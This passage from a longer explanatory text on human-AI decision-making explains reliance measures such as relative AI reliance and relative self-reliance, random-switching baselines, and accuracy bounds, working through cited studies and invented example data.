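Researchers still use this design, including to study questions that judge-advisor studies once asked about human advisors. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what happens when people consult several AIs at once. The 348 people in their analysis each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. After each first prediction, participants read the advice of one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 35 of the 50 cases, with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. When the AIs disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba counted a switch if the person moved to the majority's answer.

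People with three AIs were more accurate than people with one when they predicted income (74% against 71%) and dating choices (a median of 68% against 64%). Five AIs did not improve accuracy further. In the reoffending task, people with five AIs agreed with the advice 85% of the time, compared with 80% for people with one. Tsuchiya and Baba do not call this increased reliance, because the other measures, including the switch rate (40% against 33%), did not change significantly. A rough calculation from these averages supports their caution. It suggests that people initially disagreed with the single AI about 30% of the time and with the majority of five about 25% of the time, so part of the extra agreement existed before people saw the advice.

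Whether the AIs agreed made a much bigger difference. With three AIs, people predicting income switched in 84% of initial disagreements when the AIs were unanimous and 44% when the AIs were split two to one. The next table separates the switches in all three tasks by whether the majority was right.

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
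|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People were much more willing to switch when the AIs were unanimous, whether the AIs were right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that agreement among the AIs fostered overreliance. The second column supports this, but the first column shows that people also rejected good advice less often. In two of the tasks, people switched slightly more often to wrong unanimous advice than to right, though this difference is probably noise. In the reoffending task, the standard deviation for wrong unanimous advice was 51 percentage points, about as large as it can be for a share between 0% and 100%. A spread that large arises when nearly everyone either always switches or never does, presumably because most people saw only one or two such cases.

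Tsuchiya and Baba interpret the extra switching as partly a response to social pressure. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", and in the reoffending task with five AIs, people who reported more pressure also switched more. But across the three tasks and panel sizes, only 3 of the 18 correlations between switching and people's impressions of the AIs were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

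Vote-counting alone could explain much of the pattern. When someone disagrees with the majority of a split panel of three, one AI agrees with them, so the vote is tied at two each. When the panel is unanimous, they are outvoted three to one. The results with five AIs fit this too. People predicting income switched 88% of the time against a unanimous panel, 74% when one AI agreed with them, and 30% when two did, which tied the vote at three each. A sensible person with no fear of standing alone might switch in much the same way.

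## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In the invented data, people switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the initial disagreements where the AI was right and in 40% of those where it was wrong. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of split into two measures in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* and developed them further in their 2023 paper. Among cases where people start out wrong and then see correct advice, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share in which they switch to the right answer. Among cases where people start out right and then see incorrect advice, *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which they keep the right answer.

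### Why half of the patterns drop out

Schemmer and colleagues object that agreement rates count coincidence as reliance, even when the rates are split by whether the advice was right. In their 2022 example, an AI gives correct advice on ten questions and incorrect advice on ten others, and a person's first answers are right on ten of the 20. Suppose the person keeps those answers without looking at the advice, and eight of the ten right answers are on questions the AI also gets right. The person will then seem to follow correct advice 80% of the time. If the questions are yes-or-no, the person will also seem to follow incorrect advice 80% of the time, because eight of their wrong answers match the AI's mistakes.

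Schemmer and colleagues also have an ethical reason for wanting to know the person's initial answer. They see a major difference between someone who was led to a wrong answer by the AI's advice and someone who could not have solved the problem anyway.

They therefore use a two-stage design and leave out the confirmation cases, because it is impossible to tell from them whether a person relied on the AI or on themselves. This removes 60 of the 100 decisions in the invented data and leaves four outcomes.

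| Pattern | First answer and advice | What the person does | Name of the outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | Person wrong, AI right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 15 |
| 010 | Person wrong, AI right | Keeps the wrong answer | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | 10 |
| 101 | Person right, AI wrong | Keeps the right answer | Correct self-reliance | 9 |
| 100 | Person right, AI wrong | Switches | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) | 6 |

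These names are from 2023. The 2022 paper uses "positive" and "negative" instead of "correct" and "incorrect", and He and colleagues kept the older wording. "Overreliance" here covers only switches to wrong advice, not all agreement with it. Schemmer and colleagues blur this distinction once, in 2023, when they write that Buçinca and colleagues had measured overreliance the same way they do. Their earlier paper correctly describes that measure as the percentage of agreement with incorrect predictions.

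### The formulas and the case for two numbers

Each rate divides a good outcome by all the cases in which that outcome was possible:

RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 60%

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60%

RAIR is the switch rate for correct advice, and RSR is 100% minus the switch rate for incorrect advice. They restate the switch rates so that both numbers rise when people do better. The ideal is 100% on each, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

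Schemmer and colleagues keep the two scores separate because, they reason, following the AI is good only when the AI is right, and sticking to one's own answer is good only when the AI is wrong. If a new interface raises RAIR and lowers RSR, it may just have made people follow the AI more, and an average of the two scores can hide this completely. Like the people in the invented data, someone with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 30% has an average of 60%, and so does someone with the reverse scores. A designer would want the first person to question the AI more and the second to listen to it more.

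Some researchers do start from a single score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars completed 16 trials each, and a decision counted as appropriate reliance if the final answer was correct. The researchers then broke that score down into following and overriding, for correct and for incorrect advice, which brings back most of the detail that a single score loses. (Schemmer and colleagues also use accuracy to decide whether reliance is appropriate overall, but they keep that verdict separate from the pair of rates.)

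### A person who switches at random

A RAIR or RSR of 60% is hard to judge without knowing what someone with no insight would score. Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer with probability *p* whenever it differs from their own, regardless of the question or the advice.

When the AI is right, this person switches with probability *p*, so their RAIR averages *p*. When the AI is wrong, they also switch with probability *p* and otherwise keep their right answer, so their RSR averages 1 − *p*. The two averages add up to 1.

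| How often the person switches | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Three times in ten | 30% | 70% | 1 |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The table includes a perfect RSR and a perfect RAIR, even though nobody in it pays any attention to whether the AI is right. Readers can therefore learn very little from a high value on one rate without seeing the other.

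If RAIR + RSR is above 1, people switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. A sum below 1 means the reverse. The difference between the sum and 1 equals the gap between the two switch rates, because RAIR + RSR − 1 = RAIR − (1 − RSR). In the invented data, the sum is 1.2, which corresponds to the earlier 20-point gap.

In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a different baseline, comparing each rate separately with a coin flip. They treated an RSR below 50% as overreliance and a RAIR below 50% as underreliance, and called reliance appropriate when both were above 50%. This shows whether people tend to follow the AI or themselves, but it is a poor test of whether they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random three times in ten has an RSR of 70%, so they appear to detect wrong advice better than chance. Someone with a RAIR of 90%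 and an RSR of 40% fails the test, even though their two rates add up to 1.3, which is more than the total for the people in the invented data, who pass.

The baseline of 1 needs adjusting when a question has more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two rates, but its participants chose among three diagnoses. Someone answering at random might switch to the AI's diagnosis 20% of the time and to the remaining one 10% of the time. Their RAIR would be 20%, but their RSR would be only 70%, because either switch abandons a correct initial answer. The sum is 0.9, so on such a task even a sum of exactly 1 could be a sign of some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

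The rates also depend on how researchers combine participants' data. They can calculate the rates for each participant and average them, as Casolin and colleagues do, or pool everyone's decisions first. Suppose two people each disagree with the AI 20 times and switch at random. One is bad at the task, starts out wrong in 16 of the disagreements and switches 75% of the time. The other is good at it, starts out wrong in 4 and switches 25% of the time.

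| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who is bad at the task | 12 of 16 = 75% | 1 of 4 = 25% | 1 |
| Person who is good at the task | 1 of 4 = 25% | 12 of 16 = 75% | 1 |
| Average of the two people | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| All decisions pooled | 13 of 20 = 65% | 13 of 20 = 65% | 1.3 |

The pooled sum looks impressive because the person who needs more help takes more advice. That is sensible, but neither person can tell when to take it. Calculating the sum for each person and then averaging avoids this problem, as long as everyone has at least one case of each kind.

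### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in their two-stage experiment on fake hotel reviews. They recruited 200 people online and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups saw the AI's prediction, and one also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most and showed the direction and strength of each word's influence. The researchers excluded one person who failed a check, which left 100 people without explanations and 99 with them.

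The AI was a simple text classifier that normally got 86% of reviews right, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right on 8 of the 16 each participant judged. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none after that. They earned 12 cents for every correct answer on top of a base payment of €5.83.

The researchers expected explanations to raise RAIR, because a person whose first answer is wrong can learn from them. They compare this to a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. If the AI labels the animal a dog and highlights the relevant part of the picture, the child may see the resemblance and change their mind. They also expected explanations to affect RSR but did not predict the direction, since an explanation could either expose the AI's mistake or make the AI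 seem competent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum of the two rates | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The RSR of 71.9% in the group without explanations seems to show that people seldom changed their answers. Schemmer and colleagues take it as an indication that people could recognise wrong advice and relied on themselves to a high degree, but the group's RAIR of 29.6% makes this hard to believe. People also kept their first answer in 70.4% of the cases where it was wrong and the AI was right, so they kept right and wrong answers almost equally often. Someone who switched at random 29% of the time would have a RAIR of 29% and an RSR of 71%, very close to the group's rates.

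The accuracy figures for this group also fit random switching. On a yes-or-no question, someone who switches at random ends up with the AI's answer with probability *p* and with their own answer otherwise. First answers were 55.5% correct and the AI was right half the time, so with *p* at 29% the expected final accuracy is 0.71 × 55.5% + 0.29 × 50% = 53.9%, the same as the group's actual final accuracy.

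These comparisons are descriptive. The published rates are averages over participants, each of whom had at most eight cases, and probably about four, that could count towards each rate. Some people may have distinguished correct from incorrect advice well while others did worse than chance. Each average also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the group could have had a modest ability that doesn't show in the averages.

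RAIR was 9.3 points higher with explanations, a difference that Schemmer and colleagues report as significant at p = 0.05. The evidence is borderline. Their test statistic of 1.95 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.053, and in a second analysis that also took trust and confidence into account, the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

They also argue that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. RSR fell by 2.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.54). But given the reported uncertainty, the data are compatible with a true fall of about ten points, which would cancel out the whole gain in RAIR.

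Accuracy is a better argument for the explanations. Final answers were 2.4 points more accurate than first answers in the group with explanations and 1.6 points less accurate in the group without (p = 0.02 for the difference between groups). Switching to the AI's answer more often at random could not have produced the improvement, because the AI was right slightly less often than people's first answers. But the improvement is oddly large, since the average RAIR and RSR would account for a gain of less than one point if first answers were equally accurate on reviews with right and wrong advice. The rest presumably comes from confirmation cases, which the two rates leave out, or from averaging over people with different numbers of eligible cases.

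The researchers suggest that explanations worked partly by making people more confident after seeing the advice. This is difficult to assess because, in their table, confidence rose more in the group without explanations, but they report the opposite in the text.

### More switching or better switching

On a graph of RAIR against RSR, people who switch at random lie on a straight line from "never switches" to "always switches". Someone who becomes more willing to switch, without getting better at choosing when, moves along this line. Getting better at choosing when to switch moves them away from it, towards the corner where both rates are 100%.

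Some factors seem mostly to raise one rate while lowering the other. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and the two effects were nearly equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). These people switched to the AI's advice more often both when it was correct and when it was wrong, so trust would have looked helpful in a study that measured only RAIR and harmful in one that measured only RSR.

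Time had the reverse effect in *Raising the Stakes* (2025). When people took longer over a decision, they were less likely to adopt the AI's correct advice when they were wrong, and more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Participants in this study tended to have a high RAIR and a low RSR, the opposite of the pattern among people who judged hotel reviews, so low switching is not universal.

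Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed two earlier experiments in which the AI was wrong on 5 of 24 items. In one, 244 people without special expertise made judgements about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgements in their own field. The dermatologists had an RSR of 85% but an RAIR of only 10%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they nearly always failed to correct themselves, so their high RSR may not reflect expert knowledge. In both experiments, RAIR and RSR added up to just below 1. This probably does not indicate perverse judgement, because with five wrong recommendations each person's RSR rests on two or three decisions.

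Liu also found that people in the art experiment who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). One would expect this if people differ mainly in how willing they are to switch to the AI's answer. Liu therefore warns against treating resistance to bad advice as a strength in itself, since someone can achieve it by ignoring the AI.

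Larger collections of data do show some discrimination. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and the likelihood that an offender would be rearrested. On average, people adopted correct advice in 34% of disagreements and kept a correct first answer in 80%. (Four of the datasets had no first answers, so the researchers estimated the rates by comparing people with and without advice.)

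| Source of the data | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 60% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, without explanations | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.01 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 38.9% | 69.5% | 1.08 |
| Liu, art | 30.6% | 66.6% | 0.97 |
| Liu, dermatology | 10.0% | 85.1% | 0.95 |
| Berger and colleagues, average of ten datasets | 34% | 80% | 1.14 |

In all the real data in this table, RSR is more than 30 points higher than RAIR. Most of that gap comes from people's reluctance to switch, so the gap is not evidence that they find wrong advice easier to recognise than right advice.

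Berger and colleagues separate willingness to switch from the ability to choose with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how well people tell a real signal from noise. The "signal" here is correct advice. Their hit rate is how often people follow correct advice after an initial disagreement, which is RAIR. Their false alarm rate is how often people follow incorrect advice, which is 1 − RSR. From these they calculate two numbers:

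*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower shares become negative. *d′* measures discrimination and is 0 for anyone who switches at random. *c* measures bias and is positive for people who tend to reject advice. The invented data give a *d′* of 0.51 and a *c* of 0, while the averages from the ten datasets give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People in those studies were therefore slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong than the people in the invented data, and far more reluctant to switch.

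No discrimination means the same thing for *d′* and for the sum of RAIR and RSR, but the two measures can rank people differently. Suppose someone switches to correct advice 10% of the time and to incorrect advice 1% of the time. They are ten times as likely to switch when the AI is right, and their *d′* is 1.04, twice that of the invented data. Yet their sum is only 1.09, because someone with a RAIR of 10% cannot get above 1.10 even if they never switch to incorrect advice. The sum is easier to understand and does not assume bell curves, but it is a poor way to compare people who rarely switch with people who often do.

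Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of loss from using advice badly. One comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to tell when to rely on it. When they applied this distinction to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law school questions, most of the loss was of the second kind, so persuading those participants to take more or less advice overall would have helped only modestly.

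### Spotting the AI's mistakes or knowing one's own

Even if the two rates add up to well over 1, that does not show that people can recognise when the AI is wrong. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is wrong exactly when the person is right. Someone who can tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong can therefore score well on both rates without examining the AI's advice.

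The invented data could have come from people who decided which answers they would give up before seeing any advice. Suppose they marked the answers they were unsure about, then switched whenever the AI disagreed with a marked answer. If, among the 40 initial disagreements, they had marked 15 of their 25 wrong answers and 6 of their 15 right ones, RAIR and RSR would both be 60%. Even an obviously nonsensical explanation from the AI would not have changed which answers they switched.

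Which kind of insight people used doesn't affect the accuracy of those 40 decisions, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to improve the result. If people succeed by doubting their own answers when those answers are wrong, an interface that helps them judge their own knowledge may help more than one that explains the AI's reasoning. The kind of insight also matters if a hospital is counting on its doctors to notice when a program starts to malfunction, because doctors who consider only their doubts about their own answers may not notice.

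Schemmer and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people should find it easier to reject wrong advice than to accept right advice, since a person whose first answer was right was by definition able to solve the problem. This overestimates people's ability on yes-or-no questions, because a right answer can be a lucky guess. In the hotel-review group without explanations, 55.5% of first answers were correct. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for only 11% of the reviews, and about four in five of their right answers were luck. Real judgements don't divide so neatly into knowledge and guessing, but many of these participants probably had little knowledge to rely on when the AI contradicted them.

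With more than two possible answers, self-doubt is a less reliable guide to when to follow the AI. A person may correctly sense that their own answer is wrong and switch to the AI's answer when that is wrong too. RAIR and RSR don't count this mistake because they still use only cases in which either the person or the AI was right, though the person can't know whether they are in such a case.

The hotel-review experiment could help to separate the two kinds of insight because people saw the explanation only after they had given their first answer and rated their confidence in it, so the explanation cannot have affected that confidence. If explanations do raise the sum, people must be gaining something from the second look, but the observed rise of 0.07 is too uncertain to establish that explanations raise it. Even a firm result would not show what people gained. A highlighted word might reveal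 that the AI had a silly reason for its prediction, or it might point out a clue in the review that the reader had missed.

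## What the rates say about accuracy and good judgment

A hospital that gives its doctors an AI adviser mostly wants to know whether their diagnoses will improve. RAIR and RSR aren't enough to determine this, because they only measure what people do when they and the AI disagree and one of them is right. How much these rates affect accuracy depends on how often such disagreements happen and who tends to be right in them.

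### From the rates to accuracy

Assume that people always keep an answer the AI confirms. On a yes-or-no question, a final answer can then be right in three ways. The person and the AI may both have been right from the start, the AI alone may have been right and the person switched, or the person alone may have been right and stood firm. Adding these up gives:

final accuracy = P(both right) + RAIR × P(only the AI right) + RSR × P(only the person right)

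Each P is a share of all decisions. In the invented data these shares are 45%, 25% and 15%, and both rates are 60%, so final accuracy is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.69. This matches the 69% counted earlier because the two changed answers in confirmation cases cancel out.

Without the AI, people are right whenever both are right or only the person is. Subtracting that from the final accuracy leaves the gain:

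gain over the person alone = RAIR × P(only the AI right) − (1 − RSR) × P(only the person right)

The first product is the mistakes people correct by taking advice, and the second is the right answers they abandon because of it. In the invented data, the net gain is 15 minus 6, or 9 points.

The next table keeps both rates at 60% but pairs a better decision-maker with a worse AI.

| | Invented data | Better person, worse AI |
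|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 45% |
| Only the AI right | 25% | 5% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 35% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 70% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Gain over the person alone | +9 points | −11 points |

Final accuracy is the same in both columns, but in the second the advice does more harm than good, because people correct 3 mistakes per 100 decisions and give up 14 right answers. The rates would probably change too if the AI became so much worse, but the table holds them constant to isolate the effect of the mix.

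Advice makes people more accurate as long as RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) is larger than P(only the person right) ÷ P(only the AI right). If RAIR and RSR are both 60%, the first ratio is 1.5, so people gain as long as cases where only they are right are less than 1.5 times as common as cases where only the AI is right. Berger and colleagues found an average RAIR of 34% and an average RSR of 80% across ten datasets, which makes the first ratio 1.7.

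The same reasoning applies when a design raises one rate and lowers the other. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points compared with explanations based only on features, and that RSR was 0.8 to 19.8 points lower with examples than without. Taking the middle of each range, examples would improve accuracy unless cases where only the person is right were at least 1.6 times as common as cases where only the AI is. This calculation is only an illustration, because the ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ. But it shows that a designer deciding whether to add examples needs to know how common each kind of case is, as well as the two rates.

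People with perfect rates can still differ in accuracy. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let both of them tell when it is right. They take its answer in those cases and otherwise use their own, which gives Avery 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. Fok and Weld use the example to criticise measures of reliance, but it is an objection only to reading them as measures of performance. Avery and Blake use the advice equally well, and their accuracy differs because Avery is better at the task.

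### What agreement alone allows

A one-stage study collects no first answers, so researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR, but they can still work out which levels of accuracy are possible for a given agreement rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) does this for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The paper's pilot study used such an AI, which gave correct advice on 8 of 12 loan applications. Someone who follows only the 8 correct recommendations gets all 12 decisions right. Someone who follows 4 correct recommendations and all 4 wrong ones gets only 4 decisions right. The same agreement rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%.

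Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) generalise the example in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. On yes-or-no questions, final accuracy is the share of decisions in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they reject wrong advice. If *A* is the agreement rate and *c* is the AI's accuracy, their result reduces to:

lowest possible accuracy = |*A* + *c* − 100%|

highest possible accuracy = 100% − |*A* − *c*|

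With *A* at 79% and *c* at 70%, as in the invented data, the formulas give the same 49% and 91% as the earlier count. People can reach perfect accuracy only if they agree with the AI exactly as often as it is right, and only if they agree in the cases where it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the expected accuracy of someone who follows the AI at random, which is *A* × *c* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *c*). With both at 70%, that is 58%. If the AI is right more than half the time, this person's expected accuracy rises with agreement but never exceeds the AI's own.

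An intervention can therefore raise accuracy without making people better at judging advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two types of explanation that are equally good for accuracy. The table applies their example to 100 decisions in which the AI is right 70 times.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 50% |
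| One explanation | 30 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Another explanation | 60 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 90% | 60% |

People who see the explanation in the middle row catch all of the AI's errors but also reject a lot of its good advice. People who see the explanation in the bottom row catch none of the errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a milder case. Explanations increased the share of correct final decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the experiment presented the AI's advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it correctly 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People seem instead to have followed the AI slightly more often in general.

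Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, *Q*, which is 0 at the bottom of the possible range and 1 at the top. They write that *Q* does not depend on the AI's accuracy and so lets researchers compare studies. The claim of independence seems to be mistaken, because the formula for *Q* includes the AI's accuracy. A person who follows the AI at random 95% of the time has an expected *Q* of 0.3 if the AI is right 70% of the time, and 0.1 if it is right 90% of the time.

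*Q* can also be higher for people who ignore the AI than for people who use it and are more accurate. In the invented data, *Q* is 0.48. If the same people had ignored the AI and kept their first answers, they would have agreed with it 60% of the time and been right 60% of the time. Their *Q* would have been 0.50, although their accuracy would have been nine percentage points lower.

### Beating both the person and the AI

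Schemmer and colleagues count people's reliance as appropriate if it leads to *complementary team performance*, which means that the person with the AI is more accurate than either would be alone. The people in the invented data are 69% accurate with the AI, which is better than the 60% they would manage without help but worse than the 70% the AI would get alone.

The formula for the comparison with the AI mirrors the earlier one:

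gain over the AI alone = RSR × P(only the person right) − (1 − RAIR) × P(only the AI right)

Compared with following the AI every time, people in the invented data gain 9 right answers by keeping their own answers when the advice is wrong and lose 10 by keeping them when it is right. This leaves them 1 point behind the AI. Two more switches to right advice would have put them ahead.

To beat the AI, people have to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This becomes very hard as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues show that nobody can beat a 90% accurate AI while following less than 80% of its recommendations. Such an AI gives only 10 wrong recommendations in every 100, so anyone who rejects more than 20 must reject more right ones than wrong ones. With a 70% accurate AI, people must follow at least 40% of its recommendations to have a chance of beating it.

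People can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 questions, someone who follows 7 of its recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it. More questions don't always remove the problem. If an AI is right on 60 of 100 questions, someone who follows 95 of its recommendations at random has a 31.4% chance, because they need to be right about at least three of their five rejections.

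Earlier automation researchers had defined appropriate reliance by performance without requiring people to beat the machine. Schemmer and colleagues describe an example from Wang and colleagues, who consider it appropriate to rely on automation every time if it is 99% reliable and the person is right half the time. Someone who does so only matches the machine, so they can never achieve complementary team performance. Schemmer and colleagues accept that always following the better party is best if the AI's errors are random, and they concentrate on tasks where some errors have a pattern that people could learn. Requiring complementary team performance makes sense for those tasks, but where the errors have no pattern, the best available behaviour would count as inappropriate under that requirement.

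Raees and Papangelis quote another definition, in which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the people in the invented data do fairly well, since they switched to correct advice 60% of the time and to incorrect advice 40% of the time. A researcher could report the same decisions as a success or a failure depending on the definition, so they have to say which one they are using.

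### Judging advice with hindsight

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person is right 60% of the time without it and can't tell when it is wrong. The person's best policy is to always follow the AI. But a researcher using the usual measures will record overreliance each time the AI is wrong. The person will follow 100% of wrong advice and have an RSR of 0%, the worst possible score.

Fok and Weld call this way of scoring *outcome-graded reliance* and object to it for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Second, identical choices can be scored differently. For example, two people apply for loans with exactly the same details, and the AI recommends lending to both. If one repays and the other defaults, the bank's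 reliance on the AI counts as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second.

Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*. Under this standard, reliance is appropriate if people accept the AI's recommendation when they should expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. What someone should expect depends on what they know. If they know only the past record, they should always follow whichever party has been more accurate, but this won't make them more accurate than that party. Using details of the case can improve on this. Fok and Weld mention photographers who let the camera set the exposure but set it themselves in snow, where they know the camera makes mistakes. The recommendation itself can help too. If an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm, a person can accept its positive findings and spend their time checking the negative ones.

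Guo and colleagues share the complaint and add that the usual definition can lead to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, it seems that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions often find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. In the invented data, for example, people scored 69% and would have scored 70% by following the AI every time, so they seem to have relied on it too little. But they also seem to have relied on it too much, because they agreed with 67% of its wrong recommendations and rejected only 16% of its right ones.

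Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition treats all mistakes alike. Following the AI when it was almost certainly wrong is a much more serious misjudgment than following it when it was barely more likely to be wrong than the person.

Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to score well. People overrely if they choose the AI's answer after a disagreement more often than this ideal would, and underrely if they choose it less often. Guo and colleagues use the same ideal to define their two kinds of loss exactly. *Reliance loss* is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to take the AI's answer as often as the real people did. *Discrimination loss* is the additional loss from real people taking the AI's answer in the wrong cases. Both are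 shares of what the ideal gains over the better of the person and the AI.

The results depend heavily on what the ideal decision-maker knows. Suppose again that people in the invented data had marked the first answers they felt unsure about, and switched to the AI's answer only on those. The AI was right in 15 of the 21 disagreements over marked answers, and in 10 of the 19 over unmarked ones. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the marks would take the AI's answer in both groups, since the AI was right more often than not in both. One who knew the correct answers would switch only in the 25 cases where the AI was right. The table gives the losses in percentage points of accuracy.

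| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Best accuracy | Best with 21 switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers people marked | 70% | 69% | 1 point | 0 points |
| The correct answers | 85% | 81% | 4 points | 12 points |

If people could have known only the marks, they chose perfectly which cases to switch on, and their only mistake was switching too rarely. But choosing the wrong cases was a much bigger problem than switching too rarely if they could have known the correct answers.

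The main estimates by Guo and colleagues are closer to the bottom row. They assume the ideal decision-maker can learn the answers in the experimental data, so the estimates include some hindsight. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. That makes it more believable that most of the loss in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. The AI in that experiment was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment was very unlikely to show people and AI together doing better than either alone.

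The hindsight objection is right that a high overreliance rate doesn't prove people were careless, and that 100% on both RAIR and RSR is an unfair target when part of the outcome is chance. But the rates are still useful for finding where advice did harm. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time and their AI 90%, with both right in 75% of cases, only the AI in 15% and only the doctor in 5%. If the doctors always follow the AI, they gain ten points of accuracy, so their strategy is good on average. Yet five patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis that their doctor would have got right alone, and a grade for the doctors' strategy wouldn't show this.

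Looking at those cases can also improve the strategy. If most of the five patients had been scanned on the same old machine, the hospital could tell its doctors to trust their own judgment on scans from that machine. Fok and Weld's own standard also depends on checking how the AI's earlier advice turned out, because that is the only way people can learn when to expect the AI to outperform them.

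## Measures that use all eight patterns

RAIR and RSR leave out the 60 confirmation cases in the invented data because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI. But in 14 of these cases, the person and the AI made the same mistake and the person stuck to it. In one, the person gave up a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

If a doctor and a program agree on a diagnosis, a hospital will probably take that as reassuring and save its second opinions for disagreements. To know whether this is safe, the hospital needs to know how often the two are wrong together.

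It can also matter when people drop a right answer that the AI agreed with. Campagner and colleagues studied orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays with help from an AI. When the less confident ones switched to the AI's answer, they were slightly more likely to gain a right answer than to lose one. But overall, their changes of answer did slightly more harm than good, because they also dropped some right answers that the AI had agreed with. Campagner and colleagues conjecture that people who doubt themselves may start to doubt an AI that agrees with them. Only seven orthopaedists took part, so one person's habit could explain the result, but a researcher who calculated only RAIR and RSR could not have noticed it.

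### Names for all eight

Cabitza and colleagues base their scheme on *technological dominance*, the influence an AI system can have on a person's judgment. They call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation. They name all eight patterns, and the table lists those names beside the two older ways of scoring.

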